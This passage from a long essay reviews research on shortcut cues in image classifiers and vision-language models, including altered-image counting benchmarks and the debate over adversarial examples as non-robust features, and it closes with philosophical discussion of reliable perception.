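Editing a chest X-ray to look as if it came from another hospital is harder than pasting a bird into a forest. Researchers can instead test a network on images from other hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did in 2018 with the pneumonia network described at the start.

A similar problem arose in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Their datasets often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that differed between the sources indicated the diagnosis. If one hospital X-rayed its patients standing and another X-rayed them in bed, for example, a network might separate the two classes by the space above the shoulders, without using any information from the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19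 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this way of collecting data a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They found that the networks relied on such confounding factors rather than on signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals.

To find out which cues the networks used, the team applied methods that explain a network's answers. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they also used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. These can learn to redraw a negative X-ray so that it looks like a positive one, and anything they change may be a cue that separates the two sets. A redrawn X-ray can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, whereas the Waterbirds researchers had to think of the background before they could test for it. A person still has to judge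 whether the change has anything to do with the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model on images from elsewhere is not enough. A second dataset may combine its sources in the same way as the first, in which case the shortcut still works. Good results on another hospital's images are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although bad results clearly indicate a problem.

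A 2023 follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examines datasets rather than models. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detective can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, sharpness is a possible shortcut there. By this test, COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had both sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. The result shows that these cues were available in COVIDx, but a particular model trained on it might not use them.

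More recent networks have the same weakness when their training images contain a spurious cue. The 2026 reproducibility study found this with tissue images that carried a hospital's colour cast.

### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

Vision-language models are often tested on the second requirement, that the answer should change when the relevant part of the image does. These models have learned from text that dogs have four legs, so a correct answer about an ordinary photograph of a dog does not show that the model counted the legs.

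Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar things so that the expected answer was wrong. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and change the logos on cars and shoes, and used code to draw altered flags, chess positions and game boards. They checked every picture and discarded doubtful ones. They asked five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had, without naming the animal. All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures.

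The table shows how often the five models, on average, gave the correct answer and how often they gave the expected one.

| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Stripe, circle or other element changed | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | Star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
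| Game boards | Row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The row for illusions includes both altered and unaltered pictures. The models were right about 78.0% of the original illusions and 23.7% of the altered ones, so the overall average of 17.1% slightly overstates their accuracy on altered pictures. The grids are a different kind of test because the researchers invented the patterns, so a model could not have learned from text what to expect and has to form its expectation from the neighbouring cells.

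GPT-5, which the researchers added later, averaged 30.7%. It got 84.7% of the chess questions right but only 4.8% of the questions about legs.

### CounterCount

Many of Vo and colleagues' boards and flags contain a lot of lines or stars, and a model that can't count to twenty may fail for that reason alone. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses small numbers. Its 554 pairs of images cover 379 subjects, from giraffes with five heads to cars with six wheels. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture and then edited it to change the count, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and a person checked the result. The main test offered four answers: the correct number, the usual number and two others.

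With step-by-step reasoning switched off, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 64.6%. Switching reasoning on in four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

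The two studies found mostly opposite effects of model size. In two families of open models from 2024 and 2025, Vo and colleagues found that the larger model gave the expected answer more often (72% against 59% for Pixtral, and 68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL). In most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models did better and gave the expected answer less often, with Gemma-3 the exception. The newer families differ in training as well as size, and the two studies used different pictures, so it is hard to say why the trend reversed.

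### PriVE-Bench

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested more than counting. Their PriVE-Bench has 722 original images and 1,469 altered ones, with changes such as missing parts, different numbers of parts, rearranged logos and unusual colours on common objects. The researchers classified each answer as correct, following the expectation, or other. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

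| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on altered images | Expected answer on altered images | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 6.4% |

The "expected" column probably overstates how often these models would follow an expectation in ordinary use. The main prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, which Sun and colleagues describe as a stress test. Some questions also required a yes or no answer. The only wrong answer to those questions is the expected one, so errors caused by poor perception would also look like following an expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes/no questions for a related reason, since these models tend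 to answer "yes".

Showing the original and the altered image together helped seven of the eight models. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, but Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for most of the open models, and sometimes made them worse.

PriVE-Bench also includes brain scans. An MRI machine can record the same slice of a brain with different settings, which make the same tissue look lighter or darker. The researchers inserted the tumour region from one kind of scan into the other, then tested whether models could detect that it didn't match its surroundings. As with the patterned grids, the expected answer comes from the rest of the image. Showing models an enlarged view of the tumour raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and reduced expected answers by 10.5, while unclear answers rose by 5.2. The task involves no diagnosis,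 so the results provide little evidence of how often such a model would miss a disease.

### Telling an expectation from poor eyesight

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may be relying on an expectation that dogs have four legs, or it may have missed a leg. The pattern of wrong answers can help distinguish the two. In CounterCount, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number, compared with the third expected if a model picked at random among the three wrong options. This comparison is less decisive when the altered number is only one away from the usual one, as it is for all of Vo and colleagues' animals, because overlooking one of five legs also leads to the answer "four".

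The ordinary pictures in CounterCount provide better evidence. On the altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more. On the ordinary pictures, it ranged from 76% to 100% and did not decline as the number of parts grew. If the models had been counting there too, accuracy should have been lower for a spider's eight legs than for a bird's two.

Another approach is to make the subject harder to recognise while leaving the parts visible. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or, for animals, cropped the picture to the legs, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Answers that were neither correct nor expected rose from about 7% to 27%, offsetting about half of the drop in expected answers. Both expectation and poor counting had caused errors, and expectation had partly hidden the poor counting.

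Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. Vo and colleagues had found that adding names to their neutral questions lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.8 points on average. Most of that drop came from the chess pictures, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points, while accuracy for animals did not change. Models seem to recognise a dog without being given its name, whereas the word "chess" may lead them to answer as if the board were full.

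#### What the image network encodes

The number of legs could also get lost before it reaches the language model. To check this, Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using features from the image network of LLaVA-OneVision, a small vision-language model. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Even in the last layer of the language model, a linear classifier still separated the two kinds of picture with 89.1% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the image network has detected.

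That conclusion may be too strong, because the linear classifier could have found a shortcut of its own. An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, and such edits can leave traces unrelated to the number of legs. The researchers also tested plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which avoid this problem and give the model no reason to expect a particular number. The linear classifier got 99.4% of these right, but the complete model got only 65.5%. So the complete model often fails to use what its image network encodes, even when no expectation overrides it.

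Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next computation step. Two models gave the parts being counted 35% and 20% more attention when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. The researchers picked the best of twelve settings for each model, so the true effect is probably smaller. Too little attention to the parts explains some of the errors, but apparently not most.

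#### Asking about the picture step by step

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, separated seeing from deciding by asking several questions about the same picture. In one example, women are playing soccer on a beach and men are playing volleyball. The model has to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and from the text alone it tends to choose "volleyball". The researchers also asked:

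1. Is soccer being played in the image?
2. Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

In both the biased and the unbiased cases, the model chose a wrong word when it had only the text. It kept that word after receiving the image in the biased cases and corrected it in the unbiased ones. On average, four models scored 9.8 points lower in the biased cases than in the unbiased ones on the first step, 10.7 points lower on the second, and 33.7 points lower on the third. Gemma 3 4B, for example, passed the first step in 92.9% of the biased cases but the third in 16.1%.

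The biased models could usually detect the soccer, but they also accepted the false description. A general tendency to answer "yes" would produce a similar pattern, because "yes" is correct in the first two steps and wrong in the third. That tendency alone would not explain why models did so much better on the third step in the unbiased cases, unless it is stronger when the text is more suggestive.

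The researchers also looked at cases where a model had answered all the questions about the picture correctly. They measured the pull of the text by

*p*<sub>ling</sub> = P(*text-only word*) / [P(*text-only word*) + P(*correct word*)],

where both probabilities are the model's own when it has no image. If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.02, the score is 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97. Among these cases, the final word was right 92.6% to 98.3% of the time when the score was below 0.99, and 89.9% to 95.6% of the time when it was higher. The text can therefore override a picture that the model has described correctly, but in this dataset it seldom did. Most of the trouble appeared earlier, when the model had to reject a false description.

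Fang and colleagues add that stronger models often resolve simple conflicts of this kind, so the bias is becoming harder to observe with such tests. They recommend harder tests, in which the visual evidence is incomplete or spread over the image. CounterCount shows that some simple conflicts remain difficult even for recent models.

### Robots that follow the scene

A model can also rely too much on the image and neglect the text. Vision-language-action models control robots from a camera image and a written instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. With the instruction, the models completed 94% to 97% of the tasks. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1%, π<sub>0.5</sub> 51.7% and π<sub>0</sub> 18.5%. Most scenes in the training data appeared with only a few tasks, so a model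 could often infer what to do from the scene alone.

The researchers then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps the scene layouts but gives the robot a different task that is also possible there. π<sub>0.5</sub> carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of the trials and the old training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The robots performed the wrong task competently, so poor motor control can't explain these results. In one set of tasks, removing the object used in the old task doubled the average success rate from 20% to 40%.

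### Is the edited image itself the problem?

An edit may leave artefacts, such as a blurred edge or an odd texture, that could cause errors unrelated to the intended change. Waterbirds has a good safeguard against this because Sagawa and colleagues pasted every bird onto a new background, even when the background matched the bird's habitat. Cut edges therefore occur in all four groups and can't easily explain the differences between them.

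The safeguard is weaker for altered animals, since the five-legged dog has been through an extra round of editing. Vo and colleagues report several checks. The models also failed on flags and boards drawn with code, which could not contain traces of an image generator. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all failed, regardless of which company's generator had made the picture. Image size made little difference, with average accuracy rising from 15.4% at the smallest size to 18.3% at the largest. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects and count them, was right about 74.4% of the altered animals, so the extra legs were detectable. A more direct check would be a sham edit, in which the generator redraws a dog's legs but leaves four of them. If accuracy stayed high, the editing would not be to blame.

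People could see the extra legs. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People answered correctly for about half of the altered animals at 0.2 seconds and about 93.8% at 2 seconds. With very little time, they also fell back on the usual number, though less often than the models did. In CounterCount, people answered correctly for about 97.5% of the altered pictures, but that figure uses the majority answer of 25 people per picture. If each person were right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right more than 99% of the time. Vo and colleagues' figures are therefore a fairer comparison with a single answer from a model.

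A misunderstanding of the question explains at most a small part of the failure. The models may have treated the fifth leg as a drawing mistake and answered for dogs in general, so Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

Vo and colleagues also gave two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but about three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could often have guessed "five" from the hint and the example. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13.0% of its answers, down from 97.3%, but it still could not count the legs and was right only 8.3% of the time.

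Another objection is that altered images are unlike any a model is given in use. Fang, Chen and colleagues point out that studies using them rely on the unverified assumption that the link models have learned between pictures and text extends to altered images. They used an existing set of captioned pictures instead and still found conflicts between text and image. The objection is also weaker for alterations that can occur in life, such as a dog missing a leg, than for impossible ones, such as a giraffe with five heads. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

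## Adversarial examples and cues that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A convolutional network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after tiny changes to the pixel values, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The network may have been using a cue that people cannot see, and it is not obvious whether such a cue is spurious.

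### How small changes add up

The simplest explanation starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and nobody may change any of them by more than *ε*. To raise the score as far as possible, add *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtract *ε* wherever it is negative:

*x*′<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> + *ε* · sign(*w*<sub>i</sub>)

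Every term in the sum then grows by *ε*|*w*<sub>i</sub>|, so the score changes by

*ε* Σ<sub>i</sub> |*w*<sub>i</sub>| = *ε* · *m* · *n*,

where *m* is the mean absolute weight and *n* the number of inputs, 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With *ε* = 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a mean absolute weight of 0.001, the change is 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. Switching one typical input from 0 all the way to 1 would change the score by only 0.001.

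Subtracting the same pattern lowers the score by 1.5. If a score of 1 means a 73% probability of "cow", the new score of −0.5 means 38%, so the classifier answers "camel".

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 150,528 weights have size 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004. The chosen pattern changes it nearly 400 times as much.

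A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss *J* with respect to the image:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>*J*)

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image but not the network's weights. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at *ε* = 0.25, a change that people can see but that leaves the digits easy to read. Training on digits with random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

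The linear explanation is only approximately true of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found many linear regions between an image and its adversarial version, whereas the explanation requires a single region. Small changes can still add up if the slopes in neighbouring regions point in similar directions. But the calculation does not explain why a network gives weight to such patterns.

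### Predictive patterns that are easy to disturb

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks give weight to these patterns because they predict the class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

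E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0,

which makes usefulness a kind of cue validity. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0.

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on ordinary images but loses its link with the label, or reverses it, under attack.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. Suppose each of the 150,528 inputs is on average 0.002 above mid-grey in pictures of cows and 0.002 below it in pictures of camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single input identifies the right animal only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the inputs is on average 301 above its midpoint for cows and 301 below it for camels, with a standard deviation of only 39, so it almost always identifies the right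 animal and its usefulness is 0.99. But shifting every input by 0.01 towards the other animal moves the sum by 1,505, enough to reverse the answer every time. Real pixels vary together, so summing them improves accuracy less than it does here.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments, mainly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They limited the length of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) to 0.5, or about 0.009 per input value if the change is spread evenly.

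The first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. The researchers rebuilt each image using a network that had been through adversarial training. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last inner layer responded much as it did to the original, then gave the new image the original's label. Only features that the robust network used should now predict the label. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network.

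| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack (limit 0.25) | Accuracy under attack (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

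Ordinary training can thus produce a fairly robust network if the images are suitable, although adversarial training on the original images works much better.

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
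3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed target, so all the cats, for example, were labeled "deer". Nearly every label in these training sets looks wrong to a person.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
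|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets works like a cue-conflict test. The new network was trained on cats labelled "deer", so it should call an ordinary cat a deer if it relies on visible cues. If it relies instead on the faint patterns that the first network associated with each class, it should recognise ordinary cats and deer. It labelled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

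The hypothesis also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same fragile features from similar data, the same perturbation will disturb both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed targets. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

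### Leakage, distillation and bugs

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both reproduced the wrong-label experiment. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to interpret the result.

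With random targets, the perturbations may contain faint traces of visible features. For instance, pushing a picture towards "frog" might make it slightly greener. Goh (2019) measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the same images using only robust features. It correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%, and a more complex classifier might have found more. With fixed targets, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed targets partly to rule out this explanation.

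Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that the perturbations are unnecessary. He trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.0% of real digits. Wallace regards both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which one model learns what another has learned by training on its outputs.

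Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network learns useful features from the first, as their hypothesis predicts. A network that labels a horse on grass "frog" has linked green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn the link from that error. This seems right, but people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels does not prove that networks use invisible cues. The results with fixed targets are better evidence. In that case the label depends only on the true class, so whatever the second network learns about the first must come through the perturbation.

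*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some perturbations contain nothing useful. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. The last column of the table gives the share of ordinary images to which the new network gave the same wrong label that images with that visible content had in its training data.

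| Limit on | Perturbation | Fools the original network | Fools a fresh network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the paired wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Largest change | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total length | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total length | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

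Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they targeted almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that networks trained on fixed targets follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's results with standard perturbations support this claim when the limit is on the perturbation's total length, but not when it is on the largest change.

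A network can also become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet changes of 0.01 altered the predictions of a ResNet-18 on almost every test image once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

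### Whether the same perturbations affect people

Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image. Many of its images looked obviously odd, such as patterns resembling television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and attributed much of it to educated guesses from features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

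Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used subtler changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed something else. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and added a mirror image of the same perturbation to the other. The limit on the change to any pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Participants chose the first version about 6 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the change.

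The mirror-image control makes it unlikely that people were just reacting to how noisy the picture was. But the effect is far smaller than in networks, and people still see what the original photograph shows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that people and models generally differ systematically, whether or not viewing time is limited.

Some attacks do change what people see. Many tests allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, assuming that this never alters an image's apparent class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that when attacks within this limit fooled one fairly robust model, they quite often affected people's perception in a similar way. Counting all of these as the model's errors would understate its robustness.

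### Buckner's argument for a theory of artefacts

If a network uses patterns that people cannot see, we may not be entitled to call them spurious just because we would not use them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes up this problem in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The features that make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples are more than accidents of one training set.
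2. They help to predict the labels of new, natural images.
3. People cannot recognise them, so our own perception cannot tell us whether they are worth using.
4. A feature can be predictive without being a real regularity in the things we want to classify. It may be an artefact, a systematic pattern that comes from the way instruments or algorithms process the data.
5. Real regularities may be worth relying on even if only machines can detect them, while artefacts can mislead us unless we understand their origin.

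Buckner concludes that we need a theory of the artefacts of deep learning before we can judge whether a network's answer is a mistake.

To support the third premise, Buckner draws on a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet only the second seems a sensible prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, because tracking some properties helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the properties that seem natural to us, but no reason to think all others are useless.

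The Gibbs phenomenon, one of Buckner's examples, shows how an artefact can be predictive. A sum of sine waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two levels, but it overshoots each jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but does not lower it. The overshoot reliably marks where a jump occurs, but anyone who took it for the signal's true height would be wrong. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues linked to ImageNet classes are a comparable artefact in images.

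### Which premises the experiments support

The experiments best support the claim that the features are predictive. With fixed targets, networks learned enough from standard perturbations to classify ordinary images well above chance, and Goh checked for leakage and found none. The claim that the features are more than accidents holds for some perturbations but not for Nakkiran's. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accordingly separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights.

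The claim that people cannot recognise the features is less certain. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study were slightly sensitive to them, though they may not have been able to say what they had noticed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Those would be core cues that the network weights too heavily, not artefacts or regularities that people cannot perceive.

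These experiments don't show whether the features are real regularities or artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images from the same collections as the training images, where an artefact of how people gathered or processed the images would be just as predictive. Several network designs learn the features, which makes a quirk of one design less likely, but all of them learned from the same data. A better test would be to train on wrong labels as before and then measure accuracy on photographs of the same classes from other cameras and sources. If accuracy did not fall much, an artefact of the original collection would be an unlikely explanation.

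Usefulness is also a matter of degree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that many weak features can combine into one that is useful but fragile, as in the cow and camel example. But a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such mixtures cannot explain the results with fixed targets, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong class.

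Buckner's conclusion is more convincing about the cues a network uses than about the answers it gives. If the task is to name the animal in a photograph, "gibbon" is a wrong answer for a panda whatever pattern produced it. But a theory of artefacts could settle whether the network was wrong to rely on that pattern in unaltered photographs.

### How an adversarial failure differs from a shortcut

In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treat non-robust features as a special case of relying on superficial correlations. Both kinds of failure involve this reliance, but they differ in practice.

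| | Ordinary shortcut | Adversarial failure |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A cue such as the background, or its link with the class | Many pixel values, in a pattern computed to mislead the model |
| Who changes it | Usually nobody; the model meets a new place, camera or hospital | An attacker or a tester |
| How often it occurs in use | Whenever the cue and the class come apart | Almost never by chance; otherwise as often as someone attacks |
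| What it shows about cue use | The model depends on the cue, if nothing else changed | The model is sensitive to the pattern, but may not use it on ordinary images |

An attack searches through an enormous number of possible changes for one that works, so its success shows that the model is sensitive to that change, but not that the pattern helps the model classify ordinary photographs. Nakkiran's perturbations reversed a network's answers even though they contained nothing that another network could use. To show that a model relies on a pattern, researchers need further evidence, such as successful training on the perturbations.

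An adversarial failure does not necessarily make a cue less valid in ordinary use. A model that processes images from a farmer's camera may never receive one in which someone has altered thousands of pixels to fool it, but it will eventually receive one of cows on sand. Vulnerability to attack matters more for security, as when stickers on a stop sign cause a network to classify it as a yield sign, and perhaps for whether a model's correct answers can count as knowledge.

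### Robustness of current models

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, conclude that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.8% of unaltered images, but none when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. One of the most robust networks correctly classified 71.1% under attacks of the same size. That figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the network on more images.

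They explain the weakness by how many images a network accepts as members of a class. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to the class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many independent directions these images varied in:

*d* = (Σ<sub>j</sub> *λ*<sub>j</sub>)² / Σ<sub>j</sub> *λ*<sub>j</sub>²

where *λ*<sub>j</sub> is the variance in direction *j*. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 10. For the ordinary network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the accepted images fill nearly the whole space, any picture is close to one that the network would confidently put in another class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of *d*, down to about 250.

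CLIP had the same weakness. The images it matched strongly with a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions and looked like noise to people. A caption of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

These numbers give only a rough comparison between machines and people. Salvatore and colleagues measured natural photographs, but people would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction, so the set of images that people recognise as cats is larger than the set of natural cat photographs. And because the search began with noise, some of the variation among the images it found may be left over from the starting points. The link between *d* and robustness is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the size of the gap between people and machines.

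Vision-language models are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) perturbed the images in a question-answering test for two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models lost accuracy. Llama started lower but lost less, especially under larger perturbations, so higher accuracy on ordinary images did not mean greater robustness.

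Resistance to small adversarial perturbations may not help a model with other difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared standard CLIP with Robust CLIP, a version trained to resist such perturbations, and found that Robust CLIP was less robust to naturally difficult images.

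## What philosophers require of reliable perceptual formation

Grass may indicate a cow 95% of the time in one region and 50% in another, so whether it is a reliable cue depends on what reliability requires. Philosophers have proposed several requirements for human perception. They disagree about whether it is enough for a way of forming beliefs to be usually right, and about whether it must be usually right in the place where the perceiver is.

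### Process reliabilism

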